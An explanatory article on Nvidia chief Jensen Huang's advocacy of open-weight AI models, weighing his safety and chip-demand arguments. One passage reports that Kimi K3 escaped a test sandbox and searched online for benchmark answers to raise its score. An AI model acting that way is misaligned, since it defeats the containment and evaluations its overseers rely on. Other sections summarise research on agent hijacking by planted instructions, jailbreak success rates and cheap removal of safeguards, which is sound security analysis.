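# Jensen Huang's views on open-weight models and open-source AI

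## What open-weight models are, and what Huang has said about them

Jensen Huang is the founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips. He is one of the best-known advocates of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and alter. He argues that such models bring AI to more companies and countries, that AI is safer when outsiders can examine it, and that governments should not restrict models for being open. He does not want closed models to disappear. Developers keep closed models on their own servers and sell access to them, and some of these developers are among Nvidia's most important customers.

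Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Its board reinstated him in all three roles on 23 November, so articles published between those dates, which describe him as having left, are out of date on that point.

### What a download allows

The AI model behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a comparatively short program that uses them to turn the user's text into a reply. During training, the computer predicts an answer, compares it with the right one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Facebook's parent company Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to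 Caulfield's Nvidia blog post *Creators to Have Personalized AI Assistants*. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

A customer of a paid AI service does not have access to the model's weights. The customer sends a request, and the developer's computers run the model and return an answer. The developer can see the request, decides what the model will refuse, and can change or withdraw the model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on the customer's own examples, but the developer keeps the resulting weights and sets the terms.

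Somebody who has downloaded a model's weights can run and modify it without the developer. A hospital can fine-tune the model to write medical notes and run it on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. A small university can study a model it could not afford to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI's capabilities and risks, lists benefits of this sort and adds that people with few resources gain the most from them.

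Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining it until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer will not see it happen. The developer cannot recall the model, because copies remain on private disks after a website removes the original. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, whereas a closed model can be fixed for every user at once.

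Open-weight models have become good enough for these differences to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the lead at several months. Both estimates are based on work from 2025.

### Open-weight and open-source

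People often call these models "open-source", usually incorrectly. The term comes from software, where it means that the public gets the human-readable code and permission to use and change it. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, has written a definition for AI that requires more than making a model available to download. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer that cannot share the data may keep them private but must describe them fully.

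Most well-known open models do not meet this standard. Meta releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without the training code, so specialists generally do not count them as open-source. A model released as weights alone is more like a finished program than source code, because users can run and patch it but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

Huang uses the terms interchangeably. In a 2025 appearance, recorded in Speak AI's machine-made transcript *Winning the AI Race Part 3*, he praised Chinese laboratories for their "open models" and went straight on to say "Open source is fantastic". The distinction matters little to his argument that a bank or a hospital can adapt a model to its own needs, because the weights are enough for that. It matters more when he argues that openness lets outsiders check how a model was made, since they would need the training code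 and an account of the data. Most of the models he praises come without at least one of these.

### A supplier to both camps

Developers of both open and closed AI models buy Nvidia's chips. Meta trained Llama on them, and Nvidia is a major partner and supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, as Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) noted. When Nvidia published its results in May 2026, Huang boasted that its platform "powers every frontier and open source model". The claim is promotional, and Nvidia has competitors, including Google, which has its own chips. Even so, Wall Street expected Nvidia to take more than a third of the whole semiconductor industry's sales in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.

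Huang's position is unusual among people with strong opinions on open models. When the head of an AI laboratory praises or warns about them, they are either the laboratory's own products or its competitors'. Huang does well out of both open and closed models and hears from customers on both sides, which makes his views worth listening to. He still isn't neutral, because open weights let organisations run AI on their own hardware, and Nvidia gains when more of them do.

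Nvidia also publishes its own open-weight models, named Nemotron. In November 2026 it told investors that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open models, according to AlphaSense's summary of the earnings call, *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. More than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use the site. If the purchase goes through, government restrictions on open-weight models will apply to a business that Nvidia owns.

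### From Llama to Washington, 2024 to 2026

On 29 July 2024 Huang interviewed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on stage in Denver at SIGGRAPH, an annual conference on computer graphics. Cook's *Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg to Discuss Future of Graphics and Virtual Worlds*, on Nvidia's blog, had billed it as a talk about AI and simulation, but much of the hour was about open models. Huang called Llama 2, which Meta had released in 2023, "probably the biggest event in AI last year", according to the transcript in Coconote's *Mark Zuckerberg Discusses AI Innovations*. He said it had given everybody a starting point, so that health-care companies, start-ups and large firms all began building AI, and researchers who had dropped out of the field could take part again.

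Huang also argued that a company that uses AI every day feeds its data and experience back into the model until the model holds much of what the company knows, and that no company should risk keeping that on somebody else's premises. Nvidia had already built a service on this idea, which customised Llama for a client and handed over the result to run wherever the client liked. Nvidia had also fine-tuned separate versions of Llama for its own use, to help design chips, write software and send bug reports to the right engineer.

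Even in that conversation, Huang also wanted closed models. He compared them to his leather jacket, which he would rather have somebody make for him, so a published pattern would be no use to him. He thought people should be able to either buy a finished AI service or build their own. Zuckerberg was more frank about motives. He said Meta's reasons for giving Llama away were not altruistic. It wanted an industry to grow up around the model, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed one.

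Huang also made an early form of the safety argument when he praised Meta for building Llama "in a transparent way", so that everybody could know it was "built properly". But Meta did not release the training code, so people largely had to trust Meta that it was.

Huang next singled out R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025 by DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory in Hangzhou. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 rattled financial markets because investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. On Nvidia's earnings call that February, Huang called it "an excellent innovation" and stressed that DeepSeek had open-sourced a world-class reasoning model (McKenna, 2025, *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings*). Nvidia had just announced record annual revenue of $130.5 billion,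 which made it easier for him to praise R1.

He went further in Beijing on 17 July 2025, in a conversation with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. When Wang brought up DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, Huang added Kimi, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, and said "they're all amazing", according to the lightly edited transcript in Geopolitechs' *Jensen Huang’s Fireside Chat with Wang Jian at the Chain Expo*. He credited the speed of AI progress partly to researchers who publish their work, and said that the next step was to share working systems as well as ideas. He then called open source "the safest path", arguing that transparency invites scrutiny. His example was DeepSeek's research paper, which doesn't quite fit, since a company can publish a good paper about a closed model. Huang was also praising Chinese laboratories to an audience he hoped to sell to, as Nvidia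 had confirmed that week that Washington would let it resume sales of its H20 chip in China.

A few days later, Huang gave an American audience a different version at the *All-In* podcast's summit on how the United States could win the AI race. When one of the hosts asked how big a threat the Chinese models were, he replied that DeepSeek's release had been "a great win" for the United States and gave two reasons, according to Speak AI's transcript. First, he said that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were the three best open models in the world and that people had downloaded them hundreds of millions of times. Because they ran on American technology, he argued, every download helped make that technology the world's standard. He asked the audience to imagine that the models had instead run only on Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's chips. Second, he said that R1 was efficient, and that a model can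 reason for longer if each step uses little energy.

The Huawei argument is a case for American chips more than for openness. It holds only while Chinese laboratories keep building for Nvidia's hardware. If they tuned their models to Huawei's chips instead, by the same reasoning every download would be a loss for the United States, and better, more open models would cause bigger losses. Huang presented the thought experiment as a reason for Americans to be pleased with DeepSeek, but it could equally be a reason to worry about what DeepSeek does next.

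By March 2026 Huang was speaking about open models in general. At GTC, Nvidia's annual developer conference, he led two panels on the subject and said, "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It’s proprietary and open." Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, Nvidia's own account of the session, presents this as a view the panelists shared. That may be so, but the guests came from companies such as Mistral, Perplexity and Cursor, and none of them represented OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

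AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, increasingly combine several models. Huang expected even a company with a closed model to use open ones for part of the work, while the closed model remained its "crown jewels". PC Gamer asked why all of the models could not be open. Misha Laskin, who runs the start-up Reflection AI, had told the panel that nothing fundamental separates the two kinds. Huang's answer was that some companies sell AI as a finished product, while many industries need models as raw material for their own products. This explains well enough why the world needs open models, but the only reason it gives for closed ones is the same as in the leather jacket example, that some customers prefer to buy a finished product.

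In July 2026, officials in Washington were debating what to do about powerful Chinese models that anyone could download. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. "These Chinese models are excellent," Huang said in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He had praised Chinese models for over a year, but now he also argued that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them and that the campaign to ban them was more dangerous than the models themselves. He favoured wide access to a closed model too, urging Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos to everyone as a service. Anthropic was restricting the model because of its skill at cyberattack and defence. Days later, Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open weights, as Fortune (2026) reported. He still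 wrote that the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open ones, according to Open Magazine's *Why NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants AI to be more open*.

Huang again said that Americans should have both open and closed models when he spoke to members of the House of Representatives behind closed doors on 1 December 2026. This time he added that the models should be rigorously evaluated, have suitable safeguards, and respect American law and national security needs, as Liu (2026) reported in *黄仁勋呼吁支持发展开源人工智能模型* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. He had set no such conditions when he praised Llama in 2024 and DeepSeek in 2025. Huang concedes a good deal with these conditions, since an official who wanted to keep a particular model off the market could cite any of them.

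## The claim that openness makes AI safer

Huang set out his security case for open models in his July 2026 interview with Axios. He argued that outside researchers can inspect an open model and find its flaws, and that a company can confine a downloaded Chinese model to a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment, so that it gives Beijing no way in. He also said that a world with many models is harder to attack than a world with one, and that defenders can build protections on open models. Finally, he argued that withholding a powerful model achieves little when people can download others. He made the case more briefly in his first post on X, which PC Gamer reproduced, writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". These five claims need different evidence, and a reader could accept the one about sandboxes but reject the one about withholding.

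### Inspecting a model

Inspection makes AI safer if outsiders can find dangerous flaws in what a developer publishes, and if the fixes then reach the people who use the model. Open-source software often meets both conditions. A programmer can read the source code and spot a line that lets one user in without a password. Nobody can find a flaw by reading a model's weights in this way, because each weight is a number whose effect depends on a great many others. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Interpretability researchers need the weights to work out what the parts of a network do, but they cannot yet certify that a large model contains no hidden behaviour.

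In practice, outsiders mostly inspect a model by running it thousands of times and looking for patterns. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes one such experiment on DeepSeek's R1. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the client, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested, and used another AI model to score the security of the resulting code. That model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample that a person had also marked.

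R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt described no client. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2% for the same tasks. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code less secure.

R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes planned a complete answer before declining. The researchers ran the raw weights, without the filters that DeepSeek might add to its own app, so they could conclude that the refusals came from the model itself. This supports Huang's claim, because an outsider testing a closed service could not have told whether the model or a filter was refusing.

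But the researchers found the pattern by testing, and they could not establish its cause. They thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code, and more plausible that training it to follow the Communist Party's line had given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected the code it wrote. Settling the question would require seeing how DeepSeek trained the model. Kimi K3 has the same problem. Nvidia's developer page for it lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

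Outsiders can also test closed models if the developer agrees. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, ran closed American models with their safeguards switched off for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), to measure the models' full capabilities. Open weights also allow inspection by people the developer would not have invited, which is useful but a smaller benefit than the comparison with source code implies.

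### Sandboxes and backdoors

Huang told Axios it was a "misconception" that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a backdoor. "You can download the models," he said, and ITPro's *‘These Chinese models are excellent’* quotes him more fully as saying that a company can then fine-tune one and "guardrail it as you desire". His claim holds if the danger lies in what the model can connect to and the company sandboxes it well.

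Huang is right about the fear that a model will send data home. A file of weights cannot send anything. The program that runs it can, but the company chooses that program and decides whether the machine has an internet connection. Without one, no patient records or trade secrets will reach China. Critics who raise this objection to a downloaded copy are confusing it with the developer's cloud service, where the risk is different. Bill Conner, who runs the software company Jitterbit, warned ITPro that Moonshot's own cloud service for Kimi stores its data in China.

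However, a sandbox does not improve the quality of the code a model writes. A company that uses R1 to build payment software will move the finished code out of the sandbox and onto its own servers. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The model produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but it never added a check on who was logged in, so anybody could open the panel and read the members' data. The researchers repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time, while a similar site for a football fan club had much milder ones. A programmer reviewing the code might have caught these flaws, but isolating the model would not have.

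Fine-tuning could remove such a behaviour, but only if the company knows about it. CrowdStrike's researchers chose political triggers because they could guess them, and they warned that other models may have their own triggers. A deliberate backdoor would presumably use a phrase that no tester would think to try.

Sandboxes are also hard to combine with AI agents, which need access to email, files and websites to be of much use. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where an agent will read them, for example in an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average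 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Any criminal who can send the agent an email can exploit a weakness like this, whether or not Beijing is involved. A company can contain the damage by limiting what the agent is allowed to access, but every limit also makes the agent less useful.

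CAISI's press release is hardly neutral, as it quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announcing that "American AI dominates". The results also do not show that openness caused the weakness, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has open weights too. The developer's care in training seems to matter more. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, and found it potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated.

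The sandbox has to be built well. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 got out of one during a test in August 2026 and went online to look for the answers to a benchmark. The model was apparently trying to get a better score, and there was no sign that it was working for anybody. Still, a company that relies on isolation should first have somebody try to break it.

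### A single point of attack

Huang warned Axios that the world would be much more vulnerable if everything depended on a single model, with "one single point of attack, one single source of failure". This supports open models only if the world would otherwise depend on something close to a single model, and if the many models that replace it fail in different ways.

The first condition is doubtful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell closed models, so a world without open weights would still have several suppliers, though fewer than now. Huang's point is stronger if it is about dependence on a supplier. As Vonk (2026) put it in *Open weights, no brakes*, a model on the user's own machine can't be "taken away from you, repriced, or quietly changed". A hospital with its own copy can keep working when a provider's service fails.

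The second condition often fails, because models with different names can be closely related. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, a form of distillation. It showed largely the same bias as R1, often more strongly. A company that switched to it from R1 would have been using an American base model but would still have had the bias from DeepSeek's training. Huang has defended distillation as "fundamental to intelligence", but the more laboratories train on one another's outputs, the less protection a variety of models gives.

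A popular open model can itself become a single point of attack. An attacker can download it, test attacks in private until one works, and then use that attack on everyone who runs the same model. Testing attacks on a closed service means using the developer's computers, where the developer may notice.

### Defenders and attackers

Both defenders and attackers can download an open model, so it improves security only if defenders benefit more. There is good evidence that defenders can benefit a lot. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) recount in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software after Anthropic gave them early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos is closed, but an open model of similar strength could do the same work for organisations that no developer has selected for early access.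 Moonshot has made this argument too, pointing to teams that maintain old code that rarely gets a security review.

Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, thinks AI has favoured defenders so far. He also expects governments to retrain open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons, according to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is less hopeful about the near term. Its post *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. One reason is that an attacker loses little if its agent crashes somebody else's server, whereas a hospital that runs an agent on its own network may have to cancel operations. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, expects AI to help attackers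 more than defenders for now because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

Criminals use closed models too. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it had banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But Anthropic could see what those users were doing and shut them out, which nobody can do to a person running a downloaded model.

Retraining such a model to stop refusing leaves its skills intact. Vonk put the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, at about $1,200. Many attackers don't need to retrain the model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, said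 more generally in its evaluation of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights were released (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is a fair challenge to the more alarming forecasts, but a weak reassurance, because nobody keeps a central record of what people do with a downloaded model and victims seldom learn which model an attacker used.

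Seven weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. It attributed their low cost largely to freely available hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to AI services. Attackers reportedly used one of these programs, Artex, to break into the European Commission's systems. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access to closed ones. It also said the weaknesses they exploited were not new, their tools were easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

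Open models have probably helped to make ordinary attacks cheaper and more frequent. That counts against Huang's claim that openness improves security, but the effect is far from catastrophic. An organisation with good basic security can still protect itself.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill

A developer that cannot rely on refusals can try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. While training K3 further, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software. According to Maier, it traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

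Moonshot then compared the filtered version with one that had kept the material. It gave each version the source code and compiled program of real software, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To pass, the model had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one on 81%.

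K3 had scored only 33.3%, as Constantin reported. So without filtering, the new round of training would have raised the model's hacking score by about 57 percentage points. The filtering removed fewer than ten of those points, or about a sixth. Most of the skill seems to come with being good at programming, which customers want. Moonshot reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker put off by the filtering could have used that model instead.

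Filtering should last longer than refusal training, because anyone who wants the skill back has to teach it to the model rather than just switch it back on. It is hard to tell from this case how much longer. Moonshot's comparison measures the model as released, before anyone has tried to restore the missing material, and much of that kind of material is on the public internet. The 90.5% score shows what the same base model can learn from it, though Moonshot has far more computing power than most attackers. Few attackers would need to restore the material, because the model already scores 81% without it.

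Moonshot said it did not want an open release to advance what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Huang had called open source "the safest path", but Moonshot, Kimi's developer, now accepts that publishing a model can make the world less safe and that the timing matters.

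### Claude Mythos and the case against withholding

Huang urged Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone as a service, not to publish its weights. He told Axios that companies should toughen powerful models through testing and rapid fixes instead of restricting access from the start. This approach is sensible for a closed model but works much less well for an open one, because its users may never install the fixes.

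At the time, only approved organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos. The public could use Claude Fable 5, which, according to The State of AI, has the same underlying model but passes cybersecurity questions to a weaker one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written after Z.ai's August release, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both still required organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work.

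Huang argued for opening Mythos up because "open models are available anyhow". Uren (2026) had made a similar argument in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The argument holds only if open models are about as capable as the one being withheld, and in July they were not. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 did not take full control through any of them, while the best models did so through 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network.

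The gap then closed quickly. In tests that Anthropic published at the end of September, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on the same Chrome software in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Vonk. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier. This fits an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the best open model in June was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

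So withholding Mythos gave defenders a few months, and the 10,000 vulnerabilities suggest that they used the time well, although finding a flaw doesn't ensure that everybody installs the fix. Huang is right that such a lead runs out, but it may still have been useful, and the argument for a delay would apply again to the next model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe also wants the debate to move beyond keeping the best models from attackers, but his reason is that he thinks the open models already available are dangerous, while Huang thinks they make the world safer.

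Much of this disagreement is about how severe the harm from AI could be. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, Huang dismissed the idea that AI will end humanity as "complete nonsense" and urged officials not to make policy out of "science fiction". His preference for releasing models widely and fixing problems afterwards depends on this view, because it assumes that the world can recover from every mistake. His claims about inspection and sandboxes do not, since a sandbox stops data from leaving whatever one believes about extinction.

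That assumption has held for cyberattacks so far, but even there Huang has seen a need for limits. In April 2026 he said that Mythos showed why American and Chinese researchers should talk, and that the two countries had to agree on "what not to use the AI for" (The Star, *Nvidia’s Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue*, 2026). Such an agreement would be hard to enforce on people who already have the weights.

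The claim that openness makes AI safer is harder to defend for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because an epidemic can't be undone the way a company can restore its servers from a backup. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, and anyone who downloads it can train it to answer the ones it does block.

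## The claim that open models spread AI and sell chips, and Nvidia's Nemotron

Huang argues that when a developer publishes its model's weights, start-ups, universities, specialised industries and smaller countries can build their own AI without paying to train a model or asking anyone's permission. More people in more places then use AI, which economists call diffusion, and this increases demand for the chips needed to run it. "Free AI should be great for hardware," he told Axios in July 2026, and he then said the same of data centres.

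### From free weights to wider use

There is good evidence that people outside the big laboratories build things that the laboratories would not. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives three examples. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use their phones to diagnose problems with cassava plants, even without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

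These projects are weaker evidence for the later steps of the argument. The cassava model runs on a phone, so it doesn't add to sales of data-centre chips. The Swiss consortium needed a supercomputer, but only because it trained its own model, and free weights are supposed to spare people that expense.

Use of open models has grown. Huang said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that they produced one in every four tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and AI services charge for them by the million. By August, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for paying customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts this at twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers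 had handled at the end of March. The comparison somewhat understates OpenAI's relative volume because it uses an earlier figure for OpenAI and leaves out ChatGPT.

But open models can gain a larger share of AI use without increasing total use. If a bank moves its work from Claude to Kimi and changes nothing else, the world needs about as many chips as before. Huang's answer, in the Axios interview, was that open models give more people their first taste of AI, and that many of them will still pay for a closed service because it is more convenient and reliable and performs better. That may well happen, but free versions of closed chatbots also give people a first taste, and they don't require anyone to install a model.

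### The DeepSeek and Kimi sell-offs

Investors have twice bet against Huang's argument. The sell-off after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 cut Nvidia's market value by about $600 billion. Huang said the following month that investors had got it wrong (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). When Kimi K3 helped set off another fall in chip stocks in July 2026, he told Axios that Wall Street had "misunderstood the impact of Kimi again".

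Chip demand did not collapse after either release. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that companies running open models for customers were struggling to get enough chips in November 2026. The investors who sold in January 2025 because they expected a glut have so far been wrong.

This doesn't prove that Huang was right about the cause. Lambert attributes the shortage to the amount of capacity that Anthropic and OpenAI were buying, and both sell closed models. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. If so, R1 can hardly have raised demand for chips by spreading through the economy, though it may have done so by prompting other laboratories to train more reasoning models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are a better test, because the same analysts think these models can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Both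 had been out for only a few months when Lambert described the shortage.

### What happens to chip spending when a model is free

A worked example shows what Huang's claim depends on. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens for a closed model. Of this, $4 covers the hardware and electricity needed to run the model, and $6 is the developer's margin, which covers research, training and profit. If the company uses a trillion tokens a month, its monthly bill is $10 million, including $4 million for hardware and electricity.

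Suppose somebody then publishes an equally good open model. Competition among the companies that host it pushes the $6 margin to zero, and the price falls to $4. If the company uses as many tokens as before, its bill falls to $4 million, but hardware spending stays at $4 million. Any growth in use then raises hardware spending. If the company instead keeps its budget at $10 million, it can buy two and a half times as many tokens, with all of the money going to hardware. Huang made the underlying point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, when he said that "something has to transform electrons to tokens".

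So far the example favours him, but it leaves out the chips that developers buy for training. Suppose the closed developer had been spending $3 of its $6 margin on those chips. Hardware spending was then $7 per million tokens, and it falls to $4 once the margin disappears. Use has to grow by 75% for total hardware spending to recover.

The example also assumes that the open model needs as much hardware as the closed one, but investors feared DeepSeek and Kimi because they seemed to need less. If the hardware cost per token fell to a quarter, the cost of running the model in the example would fall from $4 to $1, and use would have to quadruple to bring that spending back to $4. To make up for the lost spending on training as well, use would have to grow sevenfold.

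| Invented case | Price per million tokens | Hardware spending per million tokens | Use needed to keep hardware spending level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free model, ignoring training | $4 | $4, as before | No growth |
| Free model, counting lost training | $4 | $4, down from $7 | 1.75 times |
| Free model needing a quarter of the hardware, ignoring training | $1 | $1, down from $4 | 4 times |
| Free model needing a quarter of the hardware, counting lost training | $1 | $1, down from $7 | 7 times |

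Even sevenfold growth is possible when the price has fallen by 90%, particularly because an agent that works for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. But "free AI should be great for hardware" is a forecast, and it holds only if people respond strongly enough to lower prices.

The example also shows why Huang and his customers might disagree. If the price is $1 and use grows fivefold, then leaving out training, the company's bill halves to $5 million, spending on hardware rises from $4 million to $5 million, and the developer of the closed model gets nothing. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that good open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading laboratories' margins. Huang says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to be afraid of, but open models could hurt them badly even while increasing chip sales.

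### Free weights, expensive computing

In practice, open models have not become nearly as cheap as in the example. A free model still has to run on chips, and Lambert argues that computing is so scarce that the companies hosting open models face little pressure to cut their margins. While the shortage lasts, he expects closed laboratories to do better, because they operate at a larger scale and design their models, data centres and chips to work together.

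The available prices fit this. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one, so it was usefully cheaper but far from free. Hosts can also charge very different amounts for the same weights. The price tracker *Nemotron 3.5 Super VL API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows that in October five companies offered that Nvidia model for between $0.40 and $1.25 per million output tokens, though none of them had to pay for the model. Some of the difference may reflect better service or higher costs, but fierce competition would probably have narrowed it.

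The shortage benefits Nvidia in the short run because it sells the scarce chips, but it also slows the spread of AI that Huang says he wants. A small university may be unable to afford to run Kimi K3 even though it can download the model for free.

### Nvidia's reasons for wanting more customers

Nvidia would have a reason to support open models even if they did not increase the use of AI, because it would rather sell to many buyers than negotiate with a few very large ones. Lambert points out that if a few large customers dominate AI, they can afford to develop their own chips, which would cut Nvidia's profits. Google already has its TPU chips and Amazon has Trainium. Open models spread the business among company data centres, regional clouds and smaller hosts, which Tom's Hardware notes have no in-house chips.

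Open weights do not guarantee this, however. Amazon now publishes its own leading open model, Ergo, and anyone with suitable software can run an open model on a competitor's chip. Nvidia also backs developers of closed models. It has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, according to *Jensen Huang – TPU competition*, a summary of the interview with Patel.

Huang's commercial interest explains why he so often argues that open models spread AI and sell chips, but it doesn't make the argument false. He also knows a great deal about who buys chips and why. But Nvidia's spending on open models is weak evidence for the argument, because the company might spend the same money simply to avoid depending on a few customers.

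Huang has a strong incentive to be right about chip demand, because Nvidia loses money if he is wrong. He has less incentive to be right about security, since most of the harm from a mistake there would fall on other people.

### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Huang's enthusiasm for Chinese open models has always depended on their running on American hardware. He said so most bluntly on Patel's podcast in April 2026. DeepSeek was then preparing to launch its V4 model on an Ascend chip from Huawei, the Chinese company trying to replace Nvidia in China. According to an unofficial transcript, *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026), Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out first on Huawei's chips.

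Patel asked why it should matter, since a model like DeepSeek's can run on any AI chip. Huang replied that DeepSeek might optimise a model for Huawei's design, which would put the United States at a disadvantage. A model's weights are the same numbers on every chip, but the programs that do the arithmetic quickly are written for particular hardware. Nvidia's software platform for this is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be ‘horrible’* described a move from CUDA to CANN as a threat to the tie between software and hardware that American dominance rests on. A model tuned for CANN would still run on Nvidia's chips, but perhaps slowly until somebody tuned it for CUDA.

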